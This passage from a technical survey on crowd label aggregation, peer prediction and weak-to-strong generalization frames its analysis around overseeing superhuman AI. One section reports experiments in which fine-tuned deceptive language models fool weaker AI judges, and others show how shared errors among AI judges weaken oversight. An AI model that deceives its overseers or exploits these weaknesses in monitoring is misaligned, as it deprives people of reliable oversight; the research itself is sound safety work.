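Three annotators give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so annotator 1 is 90% accurate. The same method, which requires no known correct answers, gives 80% for annotator 2 and 60% for annotator 3. The equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, which the researcher can rule out only by assuming that annotators are right more often than not.

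### Difficult items and labelling rules

The Dawid–Skene model gives an annotator the same error rates on every item of a class, however hard the item is. The GLAD model (for "generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties"), from 2009, drops this assumption. As Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, present it, the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ))

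where αⱼ measures the annotator's skill and βᵢ how easy the item is. An annotator with a skill of 2 is 88% accurate on an item with β = 1 and 55% accurate when β = 0.1. In the original model β is always positive, so an annotator with positive skill never falls below 50% on any item. GLAD therefore allows for items on which everyone guesses, but not for items that mislead competent annotators. The code reviewer's unfamiliar flaws are of the misleading kind.

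Goh and colleagues themselves address items with few annotations. They train a classifier on the majority-vote labels and combine its predictions with the annotators' answers. Each annotator's weight is

w = 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − A)

where s is how often the annotator agrees with others on the same items and A is the estimated accuracy of always choosing the most common class. With A at 50%, an annotator who agrees with the others 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.8, and one who agrees 60% of the time gets 0.2. On image data the method beat both Dawid–Skene and GLAD. But an annotator who is often alone in being right gets a low weight, and a classifier trained on majority labels can learn the majority's mistakes.

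In data programming, the approach behind Snorkel, labelling functions take the annotators' place. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, applied the same statistics to verifiers, which are models that judge whether an answer is correct. If Sᵢ is the verdict of verifier i and Y is 1 when the answer really is correct, their model requires for every pair of verifiers that

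P(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = P(Sᵢ | Y=1) P(Sⱼ | Y=1) P(Y=1) + P(Sᵢ | Y=0) P(Sⱼ | Y=0) P(Y=0)

The left side comes from counting verdicts. The researchers estimated P(Y=1), the share of correct answers, from a small labelled set, and used gradient descent to find the accuracies that best fit all the pairs. The agreement equation above is a special case. A plain majority vote is often enough when the combined labels are only used to train a student, but these models help more when the labels themselves need to be right.

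### Errors that annotators share

All the calculations so far multiply the annotators' probabilities together. This is legitimate only if their answers are conditionally independent given the true label:

P(l₁, …, lₙ | Y = c) = P(l₁ | Y = c) × … × P(lₙ | Y = c)

Conditional independence means that, once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one annotator got an item wrong doesn't help predict whether another did. Sinha and colleagues defend a version of this assumption by arguing that crowd workers generally do not know each other and cannot see each other's answers. Those conditions rule out copying and methods in which annotators argue with one another, but two strangers can still make the same mistake because they had the same education or because the item is misleading.

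A small change to the jury example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of the items are misleading, and each annotator is right on only 20% of those and about 76% of the rest. Each annotator is still 70% accurate overall, and their errors on any particular item are still independent. The table compares the majority's accuracy in this case with its accuracy when errors are independent given the true label.

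| Annotators | Independent errors | A tenth of items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 82% |
| 25 | 98% | just under 90% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

With up to five annotators, the two crowds are about equally accurate. Beyond that, the second crowd stops improving, because adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong on misleading items. This happens even though its annotators' errors are only weakly correlated. Two of them are both wrong on 11.8% of items, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, which is a correlation of about 0.13. The average vote of n annotators with correlation ρ has the same variance as the average vote of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent annotators. By this measure, 25 annotators with a correlation of 0.13 are equivalent to about six independent ones, and no crowd with that correlation, however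 large, is equivalent to more than about eight.

Disagreement doesn't reveal the remaining errors either. With 100 annotators, about 80 agree on the wrong answer to a misleading item, while about 76 agree on the right answer to an ordinary one. GLAD would therefore estimate that the misleading items are slightly easier than the others. The Dawid–Skene model would estimate each annotator's accuracy at 76% instead of 70%, because each agrees with a large majority that often. If 20 out of 25 annotators then gave the wrong answer, the model's odds in favour of that answer would be more than 30 million to one. The problem could be worse with the code reviewers. If none of them knows a certain kind of flaw, they all pass a program with that flaw, and their labels agree completely.

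Shared errors also distort the estimates of each annotator's accuracy. Suppose annotator 1 is 90% accurate and errs independently of the others, while annotators 2 and 3 are 60% accurate and always give the same answer. Annotator 1 then agrees with each of them on 58% of items. With these agreement rates, the agreement equations give an accuracy of 58% for annotator 1 and 100% for the other two. The weighted vote would therefore always follow annotators 2 and 3, even though annotator 1 is the most accurate.

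Small biases grow in the same way when annotators share them. Singer and colleagues studied whether aggregated labels treat two groups of people equally, and found that in small crowds a bias common to all annotators can grow roughly with the square root of their number. Suppose each annotator calls comments by one group of writers toxic with probability 55% and similar comments by another group toxic with probability 45%. A majority of 101 such annotators, voting independently, would call about 84% of the first group's comments toxic and 16% of the second's, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to almost 70.

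Younesian, Hong and colleagues (2020) note in *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models* that aggregating labels can fail on difficult items that most annotators get wrong. To address this, they had an expert relabel the most informative 10% of the data, which brought one classifier's accuracy above 90%. People overseeing superhuman work can't use this remedy because they have no such expert to ask.

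### Modelling the dependence

One response is to model the dependence. Snorkel, for example, can include a term for each pair of labelling functions with correlated outputs, so that two near-copies of the same rule do not count as two independent votes. In the example above, a researcher who knew that annotators 2 and 3 were copies could treat them as one. But that would leave only two independent sources, and the agreement equations need at least three.

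This approach needs a varied crowd, in which enough annotators do not share the error, and some way to find out which annotators share errors. If everyone shares the error, no model of the labels alone can find it. For example, if 80% of reviewers pass a program, the labels are the same whether the program is flawed or sound. To tell which it is, the researcher needs another source of information, such as known answers to some items or something else the annotators know.

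### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 to ask each annotator to answer the question and to predict how others will answer. Their rule selects the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted, even if another answer is more common.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. Suppose 65% vote yes and 35% no. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree and predict, on average, that 90% will vote yes. The no voters know that Philadelphia is a tempting answer, so they predict 75%. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 85%, which leaves about 15% for "no". Because "no" actually gets 35%, it is the surprisingly popular answer, which in this case is also the correct one.

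The rule has a justification beyond this example. Suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it weren't. Nobody is certain whether it is the capital, so everyone predicts a yes vote between those two figures. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so only 65% vote yes and there are more no votes than anyone predicted. If it were the capital, 95% would vote yes, which is also more than anyone predicted. Either way, the correct answer gets more votes than people expect.

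This rule can recover the truth in the failing case above, but only if the 20% who answer correctly have some idea why the others don't. If they guessed, their predictions carry no useful information. A reviewer who finds an obscure flaw in a program may well predict that most colleagues will miss it, and the rule can then select that reviewer's answer. If no reviewer finds the flaw, they all pass the program and predict that everyone else will too, so no answer is surprisingly popular.

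Asking annotators for predictions also makes their work harder. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) describes a scheme in which workers answer a question and predict the distribution of answers, and identifies several obstacles to using it when students grade one another.

### Paying annotators for honest answers

So far we have assumed that annotators report what they believe, but some may not bother to look at the item, and some may lie. Peer prediction addresses this problem by paying annotators according to how their answers relate to those of their peers. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) defines peer prediction as eliciting information without verification, in settings where ground truth need not exist.

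Paying reviewers simply for agreeing with each other would encourage them to hide unusual observations. Suppose each of two reviewers finds a flaw in 5% of programs, and when one finds a flaw, the other finds one 40% of the time. A reviewer who finds a flaw has a 40% chance of agreeing with the other if they report it, and a 60% chance if they keep quiet.

Peer prediction rewards an answer for improving the prediction of another person's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a rule of this kind to score language models. An "expert", which can be a weak model, estimates how likely a target's answer Aₜ is before and after seeing the source's answer Aₛ. The source earns

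log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ)

When a reviewer who has found a flaw reports it, the expert's probability that the other reviewer will report one rises from 5% to 40%. With natural logarithms, the reward is log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 if the other reviewer does and log(0.60/0.95) = −0.46 if not, so the average reward is 0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.56. If the reviewer reports the program as sound instead, the average reward is −0.17. Reporting the flaw therefore has the higher average reward, even though the other reviewer will probably disagree. The reward is zero for an answer that leaves the expert's probability unchanged.

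*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the original peer-prediction method, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005. The method scores each annotator's answer using a peer's answer. If all annotators share the same prior beliefs and expect one another to be honest, each does best by being honest too. But honesty is only one equilibrium, and others in which nobody reports anything informative can reward annotators at least as well. The method also requires each annotator's observation to be statistically related to the peer's answer. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a proposed scheme for honest grading whose score didn't depend on what the grader had observed, so it couldn't reward the grader for reporting that observation.

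Qiu and colleagues state a stronger theorem for their rule. When participants share a prior, no equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward than the honest one. For participants with different priors, they prove an approximate version that needs large and varied pools of participants and experts. The more beliefs vary, the larger the pools their bound requires. If its two measures of variation add up to 2 and there are four possible answers, the bound requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts for honesty to be within 0.1 of the best strategy with 95% probability.

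Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, raise the more basic objection that annotators may be able to coordinate on something easier to judge than the quality of the work. Students who grade essays, for example, could all base their grades on length and so agree with one another without reading anything. Gao and colleagues showed that this problem is unavoidable for peer prediction whenever such easily judged signals exist. Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because its model includes only a private answer that each participant can report or distort, and no other features that all participants can see. Gao and colleagues instead propose having trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, check a small number of items. This simpler scheme gave stronger guarantees than a large class of peer-prediction mechanisms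 while needing less ground truth.

### Language models as annotators

For a while, researchers asked whether language models could join or replace human crowds. In 2023, He, Huang and colleagues had 415 crowd workers sort 3,177 sentence segments from scientific abstracts into five types, such as "method" and "finding" (*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, 2024). Twenty workers labelled each segment in each of two interface versions, and a biomedical expert's labels served as ground truth.

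| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the crowd, by interface | 48% and 44% |
| Best crowd result | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Best combination of GPT-4 and the crowd | 87.5% |

The best crowd result came from a simplified Dawid–Skene model with a single accuracy for each worker, and it depended on trusted labels. One of the researchers labelled ten abstracts in every batch to help identify poor workers, and the analysis left out all submissions from excluded workers. With all workers included, the same model reached only 52% on the same interface. GPT-4 and the crowd complemented each other, because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other types. Still, only 2 of the 16 combinations of interface and aggregation method beat GPT-4 alone, and the researchers could not have known which two without the expert's labels.

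More recent work combines the judgments of many models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. Their system, Weaver, then used 33 verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters to choose one answer. Its choice was right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for the first answer and 72.2% for the most common one. A perfect verifier would have scored 91.9%, because none of the 100 answers to the remaining questions was correct. Giving equal weight to ten highly ranked verifiers scored only 69.1%, so most of the gain came from how Weaver selected and weighted the verifiers.

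This is good evidence that the statistical methods of crowdsourcing also work for AI judges. Weaver used correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often answers were right. But the verifiers were similar in size to the model they judged, and people already had answers to the problems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute partly to correlated biases on hard examples.

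Researchers can measure how often models share errors when the correct answers are available. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors affect a majority vote in the same way whatever their cause.

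Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure counts only the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

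Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%, of the questions if they erred independently. If they agree on 80% instead, κ is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Harder questions increased it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation. Goel and colleagues warn that this trend could undermine juries of AI models, whose value comes from the models' independence. Neither paper covers the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

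Shared errors also affect judgements by a single model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the correct ones, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The second effect is more serious when the overseer is weaker than the student. Goel and colleagues found that each of nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another family as 67% correct.

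Peer prediction might avoid these problems, since the expert doesn't have to know the right answer. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models of up to 405 billion parameters. A conventional AI judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive, to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert scoring the answers had only 135 million parameters.

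The experiment is encouraging about deception, but it does not show that peer prediction can correct errors that models share. The 8-billion-parameter model had been more truthful before the harmful fine-tuning, so the peer-prediction training may only have restored answers that it could already give. The theorem defines honesty as reporting one's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If most participants share a mistaken belief, reporting it honestly helps the expert predict the others' answers and so earns a high score.

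## How a trained model can become more accurate than its labels

Aggregation cannot correct a mistake that every annotator makes, because the labels alone contain no evidence of it. A student trained on the same labels can sometimes correct such a mistake, because it also has the inputs and whatever it learned about them in pretraining. The experiments on handwritten digits showed this for random errors. But a weak model's errors are not random in the same way, because it will usually repeat a mistake when given the same input again.

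Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that the usual noise models don't fit. Their example is a rule that labels film reviews as positive if they contain the word "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and abstains on the rest. A review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden" gets the label "positive" every time the rule is applied. The flip probability ρ(x) is 1 for the reviews that the rule gets wrong and 0 for the others it labels, so the errors don't come from a separate process that randomly flips correct labels.

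This rules out class-conditional and Tsybakov noise, and Lang and colleagues consider even the instance-dependent model arguably inappropriate. Even if the rule were described as an extreme case of instance-dependent noise, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels would be the rule itself, so a flexible student with enough data would just copy it.

### Errors that look random to the student

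A supervisor's errors can be fully determined by the input and still look random to a student that uses different features. Suppose a supervisor uses customers' complaints to label each product as faulty or sound, while the student sees only a photograph of it. Some complaints are misleading, but nothing in the photographs shows which ones, so the student cannot predict the supervisor's mistakes.

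Blum and Mitchell studied this situation in 1998 under the name co-training. As Lang and colleagues restate it, each input has two "views". The supervisor uses one and the student uses the other, and the views are independent given the true class. Take a task with two classes, and let α be the share of wrong labels in one class and e the student's true error rate on it. The student disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong, so

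disagreement = (1 − e)α + e(1 − α) = α + (1 − 2α)e

e = (disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α)

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 26% of them, its true error rate is 0.06/0.6, or 10%. This is the same calculation as for class-conditional noise, so the reply is correct in this case and the older theory applies.

But most strong students can use all the information the supervisor uses. A large language model can detect the word "incredible" as easily as the rule can. Whether an error behaves like noise therefore depends on the student as well as the labels, but the standard noise models describe only the labels and inputs. To use noise theory here, a researcher would first have to show that the student can't predict the supervisor's errors, or at least won't learn to. That would be hard to show for the code reviewer, because a model trained on a lot of human writing about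 code may already be able to predict what reviewers tend to overlook.

### Pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion

A label that comes from a rule or a model is often called a pseudolabel. Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a student can improve on its pseudolabels. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student is more accurate than the pseudolabels on the inputs that have them. In *coverage expansion*, it also does well on inputs without pseudolabels.

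They tested for both on IMDb, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, using a version of the "incredible" and "horrible" rule that counts how often each word occurs. The rule labelled only 6% of the reviews, and they trained two simple students on these labels. The first used only which words a review contains (a "bag of words"). The second was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The table gives their accuracy on the test reviews.

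| Reviews | Share of all reviews | Rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 2% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, not labelled | 46% | none | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, not labelled | 48% | none | 0% | 74.9% |
| All | 100% | none | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The bag-of-words student copied the rule and classified all other reviews as negative. The SentenceBERT student corrected more than half of the rule's errors on negative reviews, and did far better than guessing on the 94% of reviews that the rule had skipped. When trained on correct labels, the bag-of-words student reached 84.9% and the SentenceBERT student reached 89.4%. The bag-of-words student could therefore learn the task, but it needed only two words to fit the weak labels.

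Theories of weak supervision had not explained these effects. Lang and colleagues examine an error bound that Fu and colleagues published in 2020 for students trained on combined labelling rules. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the rule mislabels a share α of each, and it skips the same share of each. The bound then simplifies to

student's error ≤ P(covered) × 4α(1 − α) + P(uncovered)

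The formula compares the true answer for each input with the probabilities that the label alone would justify. With α = 0.2, a label is right with probability 0.8, so those probabilities are 0.8 for the labelled class and 0.2 for the other. They differ from the truth by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 on a correctly labelled input and by 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 on a mislabelled one. The average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64, so the bound on the student's error is 64% on covered inputs, even though only 20% of their labels are wrong. The bound also counts every uncovered input as an error, although random guessing would get half of them right. For the film reviews, the uncovered inputs alone contribute 94 percentage points to the bound, while the SentenceBERT student's actual error was about 18%.

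The bound is so loose because it does not depend on the student model, so it is the same for a bag-of-words model as for SentenceBERT. The 2016 paper that introduced data programming has a different problem because it assumed that the input provides no further information about the true answer once the pseudolabel is known. If that were true, training a student on the inputs could not improve on the labels.

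Much of the research on weak supervision studies how to combine several rules into one label. Lang and colleagues remark that, in experiments, most of these methods do not beat a majority vote by a significant margin once the final classifier has been trained. This suggests that much of a model's gain in accuracy over its labels comes from training.

### Why copying an error can be costly

To explain that advantage, Lang and colleagues use a property called expansion. It relies on two other ideas.

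The *neighbourhood* of an input is a set of similar inputs, such as the paraphrases of a review. A student is *robust* at an input if it gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. The rule labels the review that complains of "an incredible burden" as positive, but a paraphrase that says "a horrible burden" gets the correct label, "negative". A student that treats the two alike can match only one of the labels. If most reviews of this kind have correct labels, the student matches more labels by calling them all negative.

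*Expansion* measures how closely the correctly labelled inputs and the mislabelled ones are connected. Take the covered inputs of one class and let B be those with correct labels and A those with wrong labels. Expansion with constants c and q means that any set U containing more than a share q of B has neighbours in more than c times that share of A:

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > q

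where N(U) is the set of all neighbours of U. The theorem needs this only for sets that the student's own correct answers could form, not for every possible set. The proof then has three main steps.

1. Collect the inputs on which the label is right, the student is right and the student is robust. Suppose they make up a share v of B, with v above q.
2. By expansion, these inputs have neighbours in at least a share cv of the mislabelled inputs.
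3. Because the student is robust, it gives those neighbours the same answer. They belong to the same class, so this answer is correct and the student has overruled the wrong label.

The resulting bound, for a class in which a share α of the labels is wrong, is

true error ≤ [2α/(1 − 2α)] × P(not robust) + disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

The student's error is small if the student is robust on almost all inputs, fits the labels fairly well, and c is large. Once c exceeds 2/3, the last term of the bound becomes negative. Without expansion, we know only that the true error is at most the student's disagreement with the labels plus α. The bound also applies only if the student disagrees with the labels, or fails to be robust, on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the inputs.

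Suppose the rule labels 100 positive reviews and gets 20 of them wrong. The student matches all 80 correct labels and is robust everywhere, and c is 0.9. At least 18 of the 20 mislabelled reviews then have a neighbour among the 80, so the student gets those right too and makes at most two errors. If it overrules exactly 18 labels, its disagreement is 0.18 and the bound gives 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.11. That is looser than the direct count of 2% but well below the rule's 20%. A longer version of the bound in the paper gives exactly 2%.

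A second theorem covers inputs that have no label. It assumes that sets of uncovered inputs have neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones. For a robust student it gives

error on uncovered inputs ≤ max(q, (disagreement − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)))

With α = 0.2, c = 0.9 and a disagreement of 25%, the fraction is 0.07/0.54, so the student is wrong on at most 13% of the uncovered inputs, provided q is no larger than that.

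Earlier theories of this kind required the student to give the same answer to *every* neighbour of an input, which real networks rarely do. Lang and colleagues required this only for most neighbours of most inputs. For example, if the student's answer changes for 2% of random paraphrases, at most 10% of inputs can have more than a fifth of their paraphrases answered differently. But their theory also requires the data to satisfy a stricter kind of expansion that does not depend on a few rare links between inputs.

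In the code reviewer example, a program's neighbours could be other versions that behave identically. The reviewer may overlook a flaw in one long function but notice it when the same logic is split into three short ones. A student that recognises the versions as equivalent may then overrule the wrong label. But the reviewer cannot detect some flaws in any version, and a program with such a flaw has no correctly labelled neighbours. If half of the mislabelled programs have such flaws, c cannot exceed 0.5. The theorem also assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong, so it does not apply to a reviewer who passes most unsafe programs.

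### Checking expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues estimated c for the film reviews by generating paraphrases, some of them with GPT-4, that removed or swapped the two key words. They trained the student five times on different subsets of the data and took the lowest expansion they found.

| Reviews labelled by the rule | Rule's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst run |
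|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound is below the rule's error for negative reviews, and there the student did correct the labels. For positive reviews, the bound is above the rule's error, and the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule. On the reviews that the rule had skipped, the student's highest error was 16% for negative reviews, where the bound was 37%, and 29% for positive ones, where the bound was 33%.

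These figures support the theory but are not strict guarantees. The researchers left out the term for inputs where the student is not robust, which would have raised the bounds. Five training runs may also miss the set with the lowest expansion, and finding that set exactly is computationally intractable. The experiment covers one task and one very simple rule. Most importantly for superhuman AI, the researchers needed correct labels to measure the rule's error and identify the reviews it had mislabelled. They also used a classifier trained on correct labels to check that the paraphrases kept their class. An overseer without correct labels could still assume expansion but could not check it in this way.

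### Roots in co-training and self-training

The idea of expansion is about twenty years older than the term "weak-to-strong generalization". Blum and Mitchell's co-training result is the special case with c = 1 and q = 0, where the second theorem reduces to the formula for e given above. In this case, each neighbourhood consists of all inputs that look identical to the student, so the student is automatically robust. In 2004 Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced the strict independence of the two views with an expansion condition.

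Self-training is a related method in which a model labels new data and a student, often a fresh copy of the same model, trains on those labels. In 2020 Wei and colleagues proved that the student can be more accurate than the labels. Their constant, written here as k to avoid confusion with c, measures how much larger the neighbourhood of a set of mislabelled inputs is than the set itself. If neighbours always belong to the same class, the theorem as Lang and colleagues restate it gives

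student's error ≤ [2/(k − 1)] × error of the labels

With k = 5, the student makes at most half as many errors as the labels. The theorem requires k > 3 and labels that are wrong on less than a third of each class. In weak supervision, inputs that the rule doesn't label must count as errors, so the rule would have to label at least two thirds of the data instead of 6%. On the positive film reviews, the measured expansion was also too low for a version of Wei and colleagues' theorem to apply, even on the reviews that had labels.

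Lang and colleagues trace the observation that students can outperform their teachers back to at least 2006, in work on compressing large models into smaller ones. Premise 1 therefore has a long history outside AI safety. Older research also offers an explanation that does not treat the labels as noisy, but researchers had to change it substantially before it applied to weak supervisors that leave most inputs unlabelled.

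### Errors the student cannot represent

A student can also improve on its supervisor because it is unable to reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. Charikar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks in which the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error. They call the mean squared difference between student and supervisor the *misfit*, and proved that

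student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The theorem assumes that the functions the student can learn include the correct one and form a convex set, which means that the average of any two of them is also in the set. Training selects the function in this set that is closest to the supervisor's labels. Because the set is convex and contains the correct function, moving from the labels to the closest function in the set also moves the student towards the correct function.

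For example, suppose a supervisor grades essays and makes two unrelated errors. It marks long essays too high, which adds 9 to its mean squared error, and it reacts to the font, which adds 16, for a total of 25. A student whose representation includes length but not font learns the first error but cannot learn the second, so its error is 9, and the gain of 16 equals the misfit. If the length error added 16 and the font error added 9, the supervisor's error would still be 25, but the student's would be 16. If the student could represent both length and font, it would learn both errors, and the misfit and the guaranteed gain would be zero.

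Real students rarely meet these assumptions exactly. When the student can only approximate the correct function, or the data is limited, Charikar and colleagues add error terms that shrink as the student becomes more expressive and the number of labels grows. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy, so it also applies to classification. They also weakened the convexity assumption by studying weighted averages of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

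Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, applied this reasoning to several supervisors at once. The student's error depends on the part of each supervisor's error that the student can represent. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Methods such as Dawid and Skene's weight supervisors by how accurate they appear to be, so they can give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out. Li and Cai proved that weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the student's error above what it would have with correct labels. This may partly explain why elaborate label combination helps so little once a student has been trained. Li and Cai also cite evidence from Goel and colleagues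 that weak-to-strong gains depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, not only on the supervisor's accuracy.

Misfit is attractive for premise 3 because anyone can measure it without ground truth. But Li and Cai show that it cannot establish whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor if the student may be unable to represent the correct function. They construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students, which differ only in the unknown correct answers. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, and nobody could distinguish them using unlabelled data, however much they had. In one world the student's error is higher than the supervisor's (4.25 against 3.25), and in the other it is lower (8.25 against 11.25).

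A few correct labels can be enough to choose among supervisors. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on the number of supervisors rather than on the size of the student's representation. The analysis covers squared loss and students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) had already shown in *Strength from Weakness* how much weak labels can add to a small set of correct ones. Their method learns features from the weak labels, then uses those features to train on the correct labels. If the two tasks are closely enough related, the excess error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of correct labels. With 100 correct labels, those factors are 0.01 and 0.1. In a typical case, achieving the faster rate takes on the order of n² weak labels, or about 10,000 in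 this example.

### Overfitting and early stopping

Under the misfit theorem, a student that can perfectly fit its supervisor's labels on all possible inputs gains nothing. But a student trains on a limited sample, and it can fit that sample perfectly without reproducing the supervisor's errors elsewhere, which is called benign overfitting.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a simple example. Let y be the correct answer, scaled to have an average square of 1. The weak supervisor receives y mixed with noise ζ, and η is the share of this input that comes from y. Its best prediction is ηy + √(η(1 − η))ζ. With η = 0.6, this is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. The supervisor's squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from shrinking y and 0.24 from the noise.

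The student's input shows y clearly, along with a very large number of irrelevant random features. The student learns the 0.6y from the labels and uses the random features to memorise the noise in each training label. Those features take new values on new inputs, so the memorised noise has almost no effect. The student's prediction is then close to 0.6y, and its error falls to (1 − η)², or 0.16. If y is either +1 or −1 and only the sign of the prediction matters, the supervisor gets about 11% of cases wrong and the student almost none.

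The student removes the supervisor's noise but keeps its shrinkage. It removes the noise only because none of its features reveal ζ. If one did, the student would learn the supervisor's prediction exactly, and its error would be 0.40.

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that weak-to-strong generalization can occur in this way when the data vary much more along a few directions than along the rest and the numbers of dimensions and classes grow. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a nonlinear student and finds that overfitting can be benign or harmful, depending on a ratio that rises with the number of weak labels and the strength of the signal, and falls with the noise and the number of dimensions. The student generalizes well if this ratio is above one threshold, and overfitting is harmful if it is below another.

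Stopping training early can also keep out some of the supervisor's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks that train only their last layer on top of fixed random features. The student learns different components of the target at different speeds, and it learns the target before it picks up the errors caused by the supervisor's particular random features. If training stops before it picks up those errors, the student's error can, in the best case, be roughly the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor error of 0.01 would become about 0.0001, up to a constant factor. The analysis assumes an infinitely wide student.

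This improvement also requires a supervisor that can learn every component of the target. If it cannot learn one of them, no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor gain. The student can reduce variance, the part of the error that comes from the supervisor's random features, but it "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) bases its analysis on a similar division between variance and bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over such randomness.

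Early stopping can keep a student from fitting its labels exactly, and ridge regression does the same by penalizing large weights. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that the student's error can then fall faster than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows. If the error is proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of examples, raising γ from 1/2 to 2/3 reduces n^(−γ) from 0.001 to 0.0001 at a million examples. The gain requires certain conditions on the amount of data, the number of features and the penalties, and the paper derives an upper limit on γ that is always below 1.

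### Bringing out what the student already knows

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. They model a pretrained language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, and assume the desired behaviour is one of them. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept, but badly.

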